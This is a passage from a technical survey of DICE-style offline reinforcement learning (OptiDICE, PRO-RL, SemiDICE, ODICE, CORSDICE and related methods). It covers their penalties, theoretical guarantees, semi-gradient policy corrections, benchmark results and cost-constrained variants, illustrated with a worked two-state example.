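| α | Weights | Chance of moving at A | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | (1.58, 2.63, 0.53, 0) | 0.36 | 0.263 |
| 1 | (1.32, 3.03, 0.61, 0) | 0.43 | 0.303 |
| 0.5 | (1.05, 3.42, 0.68, 0) | 0.52 | 0.342 |
| 0.25 | (0.53, 4.21, 0.84, 0) | 0.73 | 0.421 |
| 1/6 or less | (0, 5, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row is the unregularised optimum, which the program reaches before α gets to zero. The optimal values of the two states are 1 and 2, and staying at A has an advantage of −0.5. The penalty lowers ν(A) to 1 − 4α, which changes this advantage to −0.5 + 2α. The weight at (A,stay) is zero when the advantage is at most −α, which means α ≤ 1/6. Dividing every reward by ten would divide this threshold by ten, so a sensible α depends on the scale of the rewards.

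Even a very large penalty does not recover the logging policy here, because the data shares come from a long undiscounted run that spends 60% of its time in B, and no discounted run from A can match them. The closest discounted run always stays at B after reaching it. If the data had followed the logging policy's discounted occupancy, weights of one would have been feasible, and a very large α would have reproduced that policy.

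With exact data shares, as in the table, the penalty only lowers the value. It helps with finite data, because a policy with large weights depends on a few records. The penalty reduces the second moment of the weights from 3 at the optimum to 1.62 at α = 1.

OptiDICE also cannot give weight to a pair missing from the data, since d = w·d^D is zero there. If the example had no records of (B,stay), the program would search only among policies that always leave B. With a small α, it would choose the policy that alternates between the two states, which has a value of one third. Lee and colleagues illustrated this with a single state and a continuous range of actions, only part of which the data covered. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm (which trains a policy against a learned value function) diverged because it relied on its own value estimates for unrecorded actions. AlgaeDICE did no better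 when α was small, while OptiDICE's policy stayed within the recorded range.

### χ², KL and a mixture of the two

For the Kullback–Leibler penalty, f(w) = w log w and the weights are exp(e_ν/α − 1), which are always positive, so no recorded action is discarded. The half-square penalty sets the weight to zero when the advantage is −α or lower.

Both formulas cause numerical trouble, as Lee and colleagues point out. If e_ν/α reaches 20, the KL weight is about 180 million and its gradient is just as large. The half-square weight is only 21, but wherever it is zero its gradient is zero too, and training may never revive a pair that it dropped too early. Their continuous-control experiments therefore used a mixture called soft-χ², with

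f(w) = w log w − w + 1 for w below 1, and ½(w−1)² for w of 1 or more.

The weights are then exp(e_ν/α) for negative advantages and 1 + e_ν/α for positive ones. They grow slowly at the top and never reach zero at the bottom. The three penalties lead to somewhat different policies in the two-state example:

| Penalty | α | Weights | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-square | 1 | (1.32, 3.03, 0.61, 0) | 0.303 |
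| Soft-χ² | 1 | (1.29, 3.11, 0.58, 0.09) | 0.302 |
| KL | 1 | (0.95, 3.67, 0.66, 0.17) | 0.349 |
| Half-square | 1/6 | (0, 5, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Soft-χ² | 1/6 | (0.28, 4.58, 0.91, 0.01) | 0.457 |
| KL | 1/6 | (0.11, 4.85, 0.96, 0.02) | 0.483 |

The KL penalty gives a larger weight at (A,move) when α = 1 because w log w grows more slowly than a square. At α = 1/6, the half-square penalty has reached the optimum exactly, while the other two only approach it as α goes to zero.

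Researchers disagree about whether KL restrains a policy too much or too little. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization*, consider it too conservative. They study penalties on the action probabilities in each state, not on occupancies, but a problem with one state shows the effect for both. In this problem, the old policy takes a good action 2% of the time, and that action earns 0.6 more than the alternative. The new policy takes it only 6.3% of the time with a KL penalty, but 90.5% of the time with a Jensen–Shannon penalty, which grows only in proportion to the ratio of new to old probability when that ratio is large. Jiang and Xie, however, call the logarithm a very weak regulariser, because the ratio inside it can become exponentially large while the penalty stays moderate.

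Both views can be right, because the effect depends on how the advantage compares with the penalty strength, α. Zhu and colleagues' KL figure corresponds to α = 0.5, at which the good action would be chosen 4.4% of the time under the half-square penalty. If α is reduced to 0.06, the good action is chosen 99.8% of the time under KL but only 22% under the half-square penalty. Under KL, the policy changes little while advantages are about the size of α, then changes abruptly as they grow relative to α. This matters most when the advantages are uncertain, since an overestimate then changes the policy far more under KL.

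### One recorded next state

The closed form brings back the double-sampling problem, because the average over next states in e_ν is now inside the nonlinear function h. Lee and colleagues prove that, because h is convex, the objective computed from single recorded next states is never below the true one, and that the two are equal in deterministic environments. AlgaeDICE's single-sample objective is biased even in deterministic environments, because it also samples the next action from the policy.

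With the half-square penalty, if the weights stay positive, the excess at each pair is

γ² × (variance of ν(s′)) / (2α).

A small α therefore brings the program closer to maximising reward but makes this error worse.

If *move* fails half the time at A, the two-state example shows the upward bias clearly. An α of 0.05 is small enough for the exact program to find the best policy, which has true weights (0, 6.67, 0.67, 0) and a value of one third. The sampled objective gives every recorded transition its own weight. It puts a weight of 10 on the moves that succeeded and zero on those that failed, as if the agent could choose the outcome. The weighted average reward is then 0.5, the value the policy would have if *move* never failed.

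The chosen policy is still the right one in this example, but it might not be in others. Suppose a safe action leads to a state worth 0.6, and a risky one leads with equal chances to a state worth 1 or 0. The safe action is better on average, but for small α, optimising the sampled objective favours the risky one, because the best single transition in the data is one where the risky action reached the state worth 1.

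OptiDICE trains a second network to predict e_ν from the state and action, because the closed form alone gives weights only for recorded transitions. One option fits the network to the sampled advantages by least squares. This averages correctly over next states for the given ν, but ν still comes from the biased objective. In the example with failing moves, the regression gives (A,move) a weight of 2.75 instead of 6.67. The other option trains the weights on the original saddle-point objective, again with ν held fixed.

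### Extracting the policy

When there are few states and actions, normalising w·d^D within each state gives the policy. In continuous spaces the usual method is weighted behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to their weights:

maximise E_D[w(s,a) log π(a|s)]

*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this method. Lee and colleagues report that it worked poorly for them because only records that the optimal policy could also have produced contribute to training. When the optimal policy is very different from the old one, there are few such records. In the two-state example, 40% of the records have a weight of zero at the optimum, and all the information on how to act at A comes from the 10% that record a move.

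They replaced it with a criterion that trains the policy in every recorded state. It maximises

E_D[ E_π[log w(s,a)] − KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_D(·|s)) ],

where the inner average is over the new policy's actions and π_D is a clone of the old behaviour. This uses more of the data, but it also evaluates the weight network at actions that may not be in the records. The KL term limits how far the policy can exploit errors there. The half-square weights can be zero, which would make the logarithm infinite, whereas soft-χ² weights are always positive.

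The undiscounted version adds the constraint E_D[w] = 1 and subtracts the constraint's multiplier, λ, from every advantage. Lee and colleagues kept the constraint for discounted problems too, because it stabilised training.

### Why choosing needs more than evaluating

A data requirement that is reasonable for evaluating one policy can be unreasonable for comparing many. Suppose one treatment has 10,000 records and succeeds 80% of the time, while a hundred others have one record each and succeed half the time. About fifty of the hundred will have an observed success rate of 100%, so an algorithm that chooses the highest average will choose one of these worse treatments. Preventing this by coverage alone would require data that covers every candidate policy well, which Jiang and Xie call all-policy coverage. No dataset can provide it for a deep tree-shaped process like the one in the first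 section.

The alternative is pessimism, which ranks candidates by a lower confidence limit instead of an average. A rarely tried treatment then has a low limit and ranks below the well-tested one. If every limit is valid, the chosen policy falls short of any other policy by at most the width of the other policy's error margin. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy, a condition known as single-policy coverage or single-policy concentrability.

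Pessimistic methods based on value functions achieve this, but they still need completeness. Jiang and Xie describe one that keeps every value function roughly consistent with the data and scores each policy by the lowest value any of these functions gives it. Its guarantee requires the function class to contain the Q-function of every candidate policy and to be complete for the comparison policy.

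### A guarantee from two realizable functions

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, obtained the first such guarantee that needs neither all-policy coverage nor completeness. Their algorithm, PRO-RL, has the same Lagrangian as OptiDICE but does not use the closed form. It keeps separate function classes for w and ν and solves

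maximise over w, minimise over ν, the sample version of L(w,ν).

The objective is linear in the next state's value, so one sampled next state per record is enough. Zhan and colleagues note that OptiDICE's upper bound is hard to analyse, and that fitting e_ν with a separate function class for every possible ν would require a form of completeness. PRO-RL requires only that the two function classes contain the regularised program's solution, w_α and ν_α, and that the ratio w_α is bounded.

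The proof combines ideas from the evaluation theorems. Suppose that the sample objective differs from L by at most s_n for every pair of candidates, and let ŵ be the weights that PRO-RL returns. Because ν_α is one of the critics the algorithm considered, and w_α one of the weight functions,

L(w_α,ν_α) − L(ŵ,ν_α) ≤ 2s_n.

For a fixed ν the penalty makes L curve downwards in w. If M is the smallest curvature of f (1 for the half square), L(w,ν_α) falls below its maximum by at least (αM/2)·E_D[(w − w_α)²]. The root mean squared error of ŵ is therefore at most √(4s_n/(αM)). Normalising weights into action probabilities at most doubles this error, and the effect on later steps adds a factor of 1/(1−γ), so the policy's value is within

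(4/(1−γ)) · √(s_n/(αM))

of the regularised optimum. Since s_n shrinks like 1/√n, the loss shrinks like n^(−1/4), and reaching accuracy ε takes a number of records of order 1/ε⁴.

To compete with the true optimum, PRO-RL has to reduce α as well. The regularised policy can lose an amount proportional to α, so α must be of order ε. The squared loss is then of order s_n/ε, and setting this equal to ε² gives s_n of order ε³ and n of order 1/ε⁶. Halving the error takes 64 times as much data. For a quadratic penalty the full expression, up to logarithmic factors, is

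B₀⁴ B_α² / (ε⁶ (1−γ)⁶),

where B₀ and B_α bound the ratios of the unregularised and regularised optimal policies.

The constants are again very large. In the two-state example, with α = 1/6, a thousand candidates in each class and 95% confidence, the bound reaches 0.1 only with about 57 trillion records and as many starting states.

Zhan and colleagues prove that the example's threshold effect occurs in every finite problem. Once α falls below some positive ᾱ, w_α stops changing and equals an optimal unregularised ratio. An analyst who knew ᾱ could set α to that value and would need only on the order of 1/ε⁴ records. But ᾱ depends on the environment and can be very small if two actions are almost equally good.

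### What goes wrong without the penalty

Zhan and colleagues show that dropping the penalty can make the algorithm fail even with unlimited data. In their example, the agent starts at A and can go to B or C. It can earn a reward of 1 at either state, so the two actions at A are equally good. At C, however, one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing, and the data contain no actions taken there, so going to B is the sensible choice.

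The critic class contains only the optimal value function, which equals 1 at all three states. The weight class contains the correct weights, which represent moving from A to B, and a second candidate, which represents moving from A to C but places the later visits at B. The second candidate violates the flow condition because visits enter C and then reappear at B, but this critic does not reveal the violation because its value is the same at both states. The unregularised objective is the same for both candidates, so the algorithm may choose to go to C, where the learned weights do not specify an action.

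With a penalty, the critic class must contain a different critic, ν_α, against which the correct weights are the only maximiser. The penalty keeps the policy near the data and also makes the solution unique, so a single critic can identify it.

PRO-RL can also work without regularisation (α = 0), and needs only order 1/ε² records, if the data cover the states that any policy visits and the optimal policy visits every recorded state often enough. The example fails the second condition because the policy that goes to B never visits C. The first condition is all-policy coverage, which single-policy methods were meant to avoid.

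### Weight caps and unknown behaviour policies

The 1/ε⁶ result requires the data to cover both the true optimal policy and the regularised one. Zhan and colleagues reduce this to one policy by adding the constraint w ≤ B to the program. The algorithm's performance is then measured against the best policy whose ratio is at most B, even if the data do not cover an optimal policy.

Unlike weights clipped after estimation, the capped weights still satisfy the flow condition. In the two-state example with α = 0, a cap of 2 gives weights of (2, 2, 0.4, 0) and a policy with a value of exactly 0.2. Each unit added to the cap raises the value by 0.1, up to 0.5 at a cap of 5. With a cap below 2, the program has no solution, because every policy that starts in A visits some state-action pair there at least twice as often as it appears in the data. The theorem avoids this case by assuming that the data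 follow the behaviour policy's discounted occupancy, so the behaviour policy always meets a cap of 1 or more.

PRO-RL uses the behaviour policy's action probabilities only to turn weights into a policy. If they are unknown, a cloning step can replace them, provided the policy class contains the regularised optimum. Ordinary maximum-likelihood cloning would need the policies to be close in KL divergence, which the theorem does not guarantee. Zhan and colleagues therefore compare policies by the total difference in their action probabilities, using another set of test functions. The cloning step adds an error of order 1/√n, smaller than the n^(−1/4) error of the weights.

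Errors in the function classes have a larger effect. If the classes miss the regularised solution by a small amount, the guaranteed loss relative to the regularised optimum levels off at the square root of that amount. Relative to the true optimum, it levels off at the cube root, because a smaller α magnifies the same error.

### Faster rates and what they cost

Most later work aims to replace the n^(−1/6) rate with the usual n^(−1/2). *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation* (Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues, 2022) drops the penalty and constrains the weights instead. Its first method uses a lemma that bounds a policy's loss by the total absolute flow violation of its weights. Because the method limits this total directly, it doesn't need curvature, and so avoids the square root in Zhan and colleagues' bound.

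The method measures the total violation by multiplying each state's violation by its sign and adding the results. In the two-state example, weights of one everywhere give A a share of 0.4 and B a share of 0.6, but the flow condition requires 0.7 and 0.3. A test function equal to 1 at A and −1 at B gives a total violation of 0.6. The guarantee requires the class of test functions to contain such a sign function for the candidate weights, which is a form of completeness. With finitely many states, the rate is √|S|/((1−γ)√n), which improves on the best earlier result for that case.

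Their second method needs only realizability of a value function and a density ratio. Its error is of order 1/(gap·√n), where the gap is the smallest difference, over all states, between the values of the best and second-best actions. In the two-state example the gap is 0.5. With a gap of 0.01, the bound would be 50 times larger and the same accuracy would require 2,500 times as much data. The method also imposes a lower limit on the density ratio, so that normalising the weights never divides by a number close to zero. This limit adds no restriction if the starting states have the same distribution as the data. Its coverage condition is slightly stronger than the standard one.

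According to Ozdaglar and colleagues, two other 2022 papers have different limitations. Chen and Jiang assume only partial coverage, realizable value and ratio functions, and a unique best action in every state, but their algorithm is computationally intractable. Rashidinejad and colleagues reach the n^(−1/2) rate with an augmented Lagrangian but assume completeness throughout. A-Crab, a 2023 method by Hanlin Zhu, Rashidinejad and Jiao, returns to the actor-critic form. It combines a pessimistic critic with importance-weighted Bellman errors and reaches the same rate under an average measure of coverage instead of a bound on the largest ratio.

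| Approach | Assumption on functions | Coverage | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-RL, regularised optimum | w_α and ν_α realizable | Regularised optimal policy | n^(−1/4) |
| PRO-RL, true optimum | The same, for small α | One optimal policy, with a weight cap | n^(−1/6) |
| PRO-RL without a penalty | Unregularised w and ν realizable | All policies, plus a lower limit on the optimal state ratio | n^(−1/2) |
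| Ozdaglar and colleagues, first method | Ratio realizable, completeness for signs | One optimal policy | n^(−1/2) |
| Ozdaglar and colleagues, second method | Value and ratio realizable | Slightly more than one policy | n^(−1/2), divided by the gap |

The example with states A, B and C shows why each faster rate needs an extra condition. Its two actions at A are equally good, so the gap is zero and the best action is not unique. A class with the right sign functions would include one that separates B from C and reveals the false weights. Each assumption excludes the case in which a single value function is not enough to distinguish good weights from bad ones. The penalty handles that case but gives a slower rate.

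Which assumption is easiest to accept depends on the problem. Gaps are often tiny when actions are continuous, since neighbouring actions have almost the same value. Completeness is hard to check for neural networks. There is no obvious reason for the regularised solution to be simple, and it changes with α, so a class that contains it for one α may not contain it for another.

### Other objectives in the same program

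Because the program treats occupancies as variables, researchers can change its objective or constraints while keeping most of the derivation. FairDICE (2025) handles several rewards at once, such as the outcomes of different groups. It applies a concave function, such as the logarithm, to each group's total reward before summing, so totals of 0.5 and 0.5 score higher than 0.9 and 0.1. The relative weight of each reward becomes another variable to optimise alongside ν.

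SMODICE (2022) is a version for imitation learning, where the data have no rewards but a few expert demonstrations are available. It uses log(d^E(s)/d^D(s)) as the reward, where d^E is the expert's state distribution, and estimates this ratio with a classifier. The demonstrations need to include only the states the expert visited, not the expert's actions.

With several agents, the program can find the best joint occupancy, but the separate policies extracted for each agent may not reproduce it. Suppose two robots must pass each other and the data contain two good solutions, left–right and right–left. Cloning each robot separately gives two policies that each choose left half the time, so half of all attempts end in a collision that never occurred in the data. *AlberDICE* (2023) identifies this failure in a direct extension of OptiDICE. It instead optimises one agent's occupancy at a time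 while holding the other agents' policies fixed, so each agent adapts to what the others do.

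## Stationary corrections and policy corrections

In theory OptiDICE's weights are occupancy ratios, but its policies scored poorly on the standard simulated-robot benchmarks. Later methods changed how ν is trained and scored much higher. The same change turned their weights into policy corrections, which are ratios of action probabilities within a state and don't account for how often the policy visits that state. These weights are enough to extract a policy, but not to estimate its value or costs.

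### Two gradients that pull against each other

OptiDICE minimises (1−γ)E[ν(s₀)] + αE_D[h(e_ν/α)], where e_ν compares r + γν(s′) with ν(s). If ν is a neural network, each recorded transition contributes

w(s,a) × (γ∇ν(s′) − ∇ν(s))

to the gradient of the second term. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODICE*, call the part on the current state the forward gradient and the part on the next state the backward gradient. A descent step follows both, so it tries to raise ν(s) and lower ν(s′).

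The two parts of the gradient do not interfere when every state has its own parameter. In a network they usually do, because s and s′ can be very similar, such as two positions of a robot a fraction of a second apart. The gradients of ν(s) and ν(s′) then point in almost the same direction, and since they have opposite signs in the update, they nearly cancel. This harms learning because the forward gradient moves ν(s) towards the value of the best recorded action.

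Suppose the network has two parameters, ∇ν(s) = (1, 0), ∇ν(s′) = (0.9, 0.44) and γ = 0.99. The table shows what one step does under three update rules, in units of the step size:

| Update | Change in ν(s) | Change in ν(s′) | Change in e_ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.20 |
| Semi-gradient | +1 | +0.90 | −0.11 |
| Orthogonal gradient | +1 | +0.71 | −0.30 |

The full gradient moves ν(s) only a ninth as far as the forward part would alone.

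### Semi-gradient and orthogonal-gradient updates

The semi-gradient update drops the backward part and treats the next state's value as fixed, as most deep reinforcement learning algorithms do. Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dual RL*, applied it to OptiDICE's objective and called the resulting family f-DVL. A second network Q(s,a) learns to predict r + γν(s′) by least squares, and ν minimises

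(1−β) E_D[ν(s)] + β E_D[h(Q(s,a) − ν(s))],

where β, between 0 and 1, takes over the role of α. As β approaches 1, ν(s) rises to the largest value of Q among the actions recorded in s. Fitting Q first also removes OptiDICE's double-sampling bias, because Q averages over next states before h is applied.

Sikchi and colleagues showed that an existing algorithm, XQL, is the member of this family with a KL penalty. XQL's h is an exponential, which can make training diverge. They replaced the exponential with max(y, 0) or max(¼y² + y, 0), which come from the total variation and χ² divergences, respectively. On one maze task, XQL scored 0 in their runs, and the two replacements scored 60 and 48.

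The first term of f-DVL's objective averages ν over all recorded states, whereas OptiDICE's averages it over starting states. Mao and colleagues explain this common substitution as a way to get more varied samples. A million transitions in episodes of a thousand steps, for example, contain only a thousand starting states. The substitution is also necessary with a semi-gradient, because the second term can then only raise ν(s), and no term would lower it in states outside the starting set.

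ODICE keeps the part of the backward gradient that does not interfere. It subtracts the component along the forward gradient,

∇⊥ν(s′) = ∇ν(s′) − [∇ν(s)·∇ν(s′) / ‖∇ν(s)‖²] ∇ν(s),

and adds the remainder with a strength η, which is 1 in the table above. Mao and colleagues prove that, to first order, this remainder leaves the effect of the forward gradient unchanged. They also prove that the loss on a transition falls at every small step if η is large enough, which a semi-gradient does not guarantee. In their interpretation, the forward gradient keeps the policy near the recorded actions and the projected backward gradient keeps it near the recorded states.

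### Benchmark scores

The methods are usually tested on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) compares them, along with SemiDICE, the paper's own minimal semi-gradient version. The table averages each method's scores over three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah). "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" data from its whole training history, and "medium-expert" data from both a half-trained policy and an expert one.

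| Method | Update | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptiDICE | full | 53.4 | 23.2 | 71.7 | 49.4 |
| SemiDICE | semi | 64.8 | 56.8 | 104.1 | 75.2 |
| f-DVL | semi | 63.6 | 61.9 | 101.7 | 75.7 |
| ODICE | orthogonal | 72.8 | 75.8 | 104.9 | 84.5 |

OptiDICE is furthest behind on the replay data, which mix many policies of different quality. On HalfCheetah's medium data, it is level with the others. The f-DVL scores are identical to those Sikchi and colleagues had already published, so the methods probably did not all receive the same tuning. But a gap of 25 points is too large to be explained by differences in tuning.

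The gap seems to come from large state spaces and neural networks. Kim and colleagues also ran the methods on 300 random problems with 30 states and 4 actions, where each state has its own parameter. With well-chosen penalties, the full, semi- and orthogonal gradients produced about equally good policies.

### What the semi-gradient does to the weights

SemiDICE keeps OptiDICE's α and alternates between two minimisations:

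over ν: E_D[ν(s) + α h((Q(s,a) − ν(s))/α)]
over Q: E_D[(r + γν(s′) − Q(s,a))²]

The weights are max(0, (f′)⁻¹((Q − ν)/α)), the same formula as in OptiDICE with Q − ν as the advantage. What differs is the condition that ν imposes on them. In OptiDICE, the derivative with respect to ν(s) is the violation of the flow condition at s, which includes the visits that arrive there. These arrivals are in the derivative only because ν(s) is also the next state's value in other transitions, and this is the dependence that a semi-gradient ignores. With the data's state share d^D(s) in place of the starting visits, the derivative is

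d^D(s) − Σ_a d^D(s,a) w(s,a).

Setting this to zero and dividing by d^D(s) gives

Σ_a π_D(a|s) w(s,a) = 1 in every state.

Kim and colleagues' central proposition is that the weights are non-negative and average to one within each state, so w·π_D is a policy and w is its policy correction. This condition applies to each state separately, so the weights satisfy the flow equation only if the new policy happens to visit states as often as they appear in the data.

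Using dataset states as starting states is not the cause, they argue. If the data follow the behaviour policy's own discounted occupancy, the flow equation for the data gives

(1−γ) E[ν(s₀)] = E_D[ν(s) − γν(s′)].

The right side involves no starting states and changes nothing as long as the full gradient is used. Ignoring the gradient of ν(s′) leaves E_D[ν(s)], the substituted term, so the substitution is another instance of the semi-gradient.

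In the two-state example with the half-square penalty and α = 0.1, SemiDICE converges to ν(A) = 0.68 and ν(B) = 1.96. At A, Q is 0.34 for staying and 0.98 for moving. At B, it is 1.98 for staying and 1.34 for moving. The weights are therefore (0, 4, 1.2, 0), which are the policy corrections from the first section. Cloning the data with these weights gives the best policy, but using them to estimate its value again gives 0.6 instead of 0.5.

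The other two methods have further problems when used for evaluation. f-DVL's weights average to (1−β)/β in each state. With β = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step, the estimated value would be 0.11 instead of 1. This does not affect cloning, because multiplying all the weights by the same factor does not change which policy fits best. ODICE's weights generally satisfy neither condition. Kim and colleagues give three reasons: the right η is hard to find, ODICE applies h to single recorded next states, and its first term still uses dataset states. In the random problems, only OptiDICE's weights and the repaired SemiDICE weights described below satisfied the flow equation.

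### The problem that SemiDICE solves instead

SemiDICE approximately solves a different problem, behaviour-regularised reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises reward minus a penalty at each step for deviating from the behaviour policy. If the penalty is α times the f-divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the current state, the best policy for a given Q is exactly the one SemiDICE's weights define. The function ν is the multiplier that makes the action probabilities add up to one.

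The approximation lies in what Q learns from. The exact solution uses the regularised value of the next state,

V(s) = ν(s) + α E_(a∼π_D)[h((Q(s,a) − ν(s))/α)],

and SemiDICE uses ν(s) alone. For the half-square penalty, V is the policy's average Q minus the penalty, while ν is the average Q minus twice the penalty. At A in the example, V is 0.83 and ν is 0.68, so SemiDICE is more pessimistic about future steps than the problem it approximates. With a KL penalty the two differ only by the constant α, and XQL, which allows for this constant, solves the regularised problem exactly. Mao and colleagues had noticed the connection for KL, and Kim and colleagues extended it to other f-divergences.

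This helps explain the good scores, since algorithms that regularise actions were already doing well on the same benchmarks. It also shows that the semi-gradient loses OptiDICE's penalty for visiting states that are rare in the data. SemiDICE penalises a policy only for unusual actions in the states it visits.

### States with no weight

Kim and colleagues offer another explanation for OptiDICE's low scores. OptiDICE's optimal policy may never visit some recorded states, in which case every action recorded there has weight zero. Those records then contribute nothing to weighted cloning, and the policy has no defined action if it does reach such a state. SemiDICE's weights average to one in each state, so at least one action recorded there always has a positive weight.

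If every run in the two-state example began in B, OptiDICE with α of at most 1/6 would give weights of (0, 0, 2, 0), discarding the 40% of the data recorded in A. SemiDICE's weights do not depend on where runs begin, so it would still learn to move at A.

The explanation is convincing for penalties that set some weights to exactly zero, but it cannot be complete. OptiDICE's continuous-control experiments used the soft-χ² penalty, whose weights never reach zero. Very small weights could still waste data in a similar way, but conflicting gradients do not depend on the penalty and are probably at least as important.

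### Recovering the state weights

A policy correction w(a|s) lacks only the state ratio w(s). Kim and colleagues compute it with a second convex problem after SemiDICE has found w(a|s):

maximise −E_D[f(w(s))] subject to w(s)·d^D(s) = (1−γ)p₀(s) + γ × (weighted arrivals at s),

where each recorded transition counts towards the arrivals with weight w(s)·w(a|s). The policy is now fixed, so the penalty f leaves the solution unchanged, like the penalty on ζ in DualDICE. If μ(s) is the multiplier on the constraint, the solution is

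w(s) = max(0, (f′)⁻¹(E[w(a|s)(γμ(s′) − μ(s))])),

where the average is over recorded actions and next states at s.

Estimating this objective from single samples introduces more bias than with OptiDICE's, because the average inside the nonlinear function is over random actions as well as next states. An additional network A(s) therefore learns this average by least squares, and the gradient for μ uses its output. Kim and colleagues prove that the modified problem has the same solution as the original if A(s) equals the average exactly.

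In the two-state example, this restores the state ratios (1.25 at A and 0.83 at B) and therefore the true weights (0, 5, 1, 0).

To test the repair, they trained SemiDICE policies on D4RL data and compared estimates of each policy's discounted return with the returns it obtained. The table gives the root mean squared errors of these estimates. IHOPE is their name for Liu and colleagues' 2018 method, which learns state ratios against a critic.

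| Estimator | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiDICE weights alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With recovered state weights | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| IHOPE | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

The state weights remove between 70% and 92% of the error. The comparison with DualDICE is less direct because DualDICE needs an explicit policy, so it was given one extracted from the weights. DualDICE also evaluates its functions at actions sampled from that policy, some of which may be missing from the data, whereas the repair uses only recorded actions.

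### Cost limits

Errors in the value estimate matter little if the only aim is a good policy. They matter a great deal if the policy must also respect a limit on some cost, such as the number of collisions. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, added such a limit to OptiDICE's program:

Σ_(s,a) d(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ C,

where c is the cost of a state-action pair. Giving this constraint a multiplier λ ≥ 0 turns the problem into OptiDICE with the reward r − λc. Training raises λ when the estimated cost E_D[w·c] is above C and lowers it when the estimate is below.

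Lee and colleagues point out that reward estimates only need to rank actions correctly, whereas the cost estimate is compared with a fixed limit. Suppose that in the two-state example each move from A costs 1 and the limit is 0.45. The policy with the highest reward has a cost of 0.5, so it should move slightly less often to meet the limit. However, SemiDICE's weights estimate its cost as 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Because this estimate is below the limit, training would lower λ to zero and return a policy whose true cost exceeds the limit.

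The estimated cost has sampling error even with the true occupancy ratios, so COptiDICE constrains an upper bound on the cost. This bound is the highest estimated cost that any reweighting of the dataset can give, provided that the reweighted data stay within a KL divergence of ε from the original and the learned weights still satisfy the flow equation on them. A larger ε makes the policy more cautious.

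CORSDICE, the constrained algorithm that Kim and colleagues built on SemiDICE, repeats four steps. It updates SemiDICE on r − λc, updates the state weights, adjusts λ using the product of the two weights, and trains the policy by behaviour cloning on the data. They tested it on DSRL, a benchmark of 38 tasks with robots and simulated driving, and normalised costs so that the cost limit is 1. Each cell in the table below gives the average reward followed by the average cost.

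| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet Safety Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Tasks with cost below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning safe trajectories only | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.45 / 0.18 | 30 |
| COptiDICE | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.59 / 1.47 | 0.73 / 1.58 | 12 |
| CORSDICE | 0.40 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.62 / 0.85 | 38 |

CORSDICE was the only method to stay within the limit on every task, and Kim and colleagues counted it as the best on 27. Cloning the safe trajectories came fairly close in two of the three groups.

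The perfect safety record needs qualification. The return reported for each method is the highest among the trained agents that met the limit. An analyst with only a dataset could not select agents this way, because finding out which ones meet the limit requires running them in the simulator. The limits also apply to undiscounted totals per episode, while the weights are discounted. Converting between them assumes a constant cost per step, so the conversion can be wrong if costs are concentrated early or late in an episode.

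In a second test with tighter limits, a version of CORSDICE with a diffusion model as the policy met the limits on all 26 tasks, as did one competitor, FISOR. The two methods earned about equal average rewards in Safety-Gymnasium (0.29 and 0.30), and the CORSDICE version earned higher average rewards in the other two groups of tasks (0.47 to 0.39, and 0.43 to 0.36).

### Filtering the data with the corrected weights

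In *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) independently proved that semi-gradient training learns ratios of action probabilities. They recover the state weights from essentially the same convex problem, but they replace the starting-state term with E_D[ν(s) − γν(s′)], which is valid only if the data follow a discounted occupancy from the right starting states. On the two-state data, this substitution would cause the same error as using recorded states as starting states in DualDICE. The error matters less for their purpose, which is to decide which records to imitate.

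Xu and colleagues also disagree with Kim and colleagues about states that a good policy would never visit. Kim and colleagues consider it an advantage that SemiDICE learns an action in these states. Xu and colleagues object that a network shares parameters between similar states, so imitating the least bad action in a bad state can make the policy worse in good ones. Both effects are plausible. The harm from sharing parameters should be greater when most of the data are poor, while the benefit of having learned an action should be greater when the policy often reaches such states.

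Iterative Dual-RL (IDRL) uses the weights to filter the dataset. It learns occupancy ratios with a χ² penalty, deletes every transition with weight zero, and repeats the process on the remaining data. Each round regularises the policy towards better data than the last, so the original dataset's bad behaviour gradually stops limiting the policy. But deleting transitions also leaves less data for cloning.

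Occupancy ratios are important for this step. A policy correction can delete a transition in the middle of a trajectory and keep the one before it, whose successor then has no recorded continuation. Values for such states tend to be too high. An ablation on D4RL separates the effects:

| Version | Robot locomotion | Mazes | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IDRL | 90.8 | 80.3 | 74.8 |
| One round only | 73.2 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
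| Filtering by policy corrections | 56.8 | 51.3 | 67.8 |

The one-round version has corrected weights, but its locomotion score is no better than SemiDICE's 75 on the same nine datasets. Correcting the weights therefore does not by itself produce better policies, but it helps when a later step, such as filtering or cost estimation, uses the weights as occupancy ratios.

### Follow-ups in 2026

*DexDICE* (2026) applies the flow-constrained program to imitation learning with two kinds of demonstrations, some of good performance and others of safe behaviour. It restricts the policy to safe state-action pairs, without limiting how often the policy visits each one, and then matches the high-performing demonstrations as closely as the flow equation allows. Penalising divergence from the safe demonstrations would make the policy copy their slowness or caution as well.

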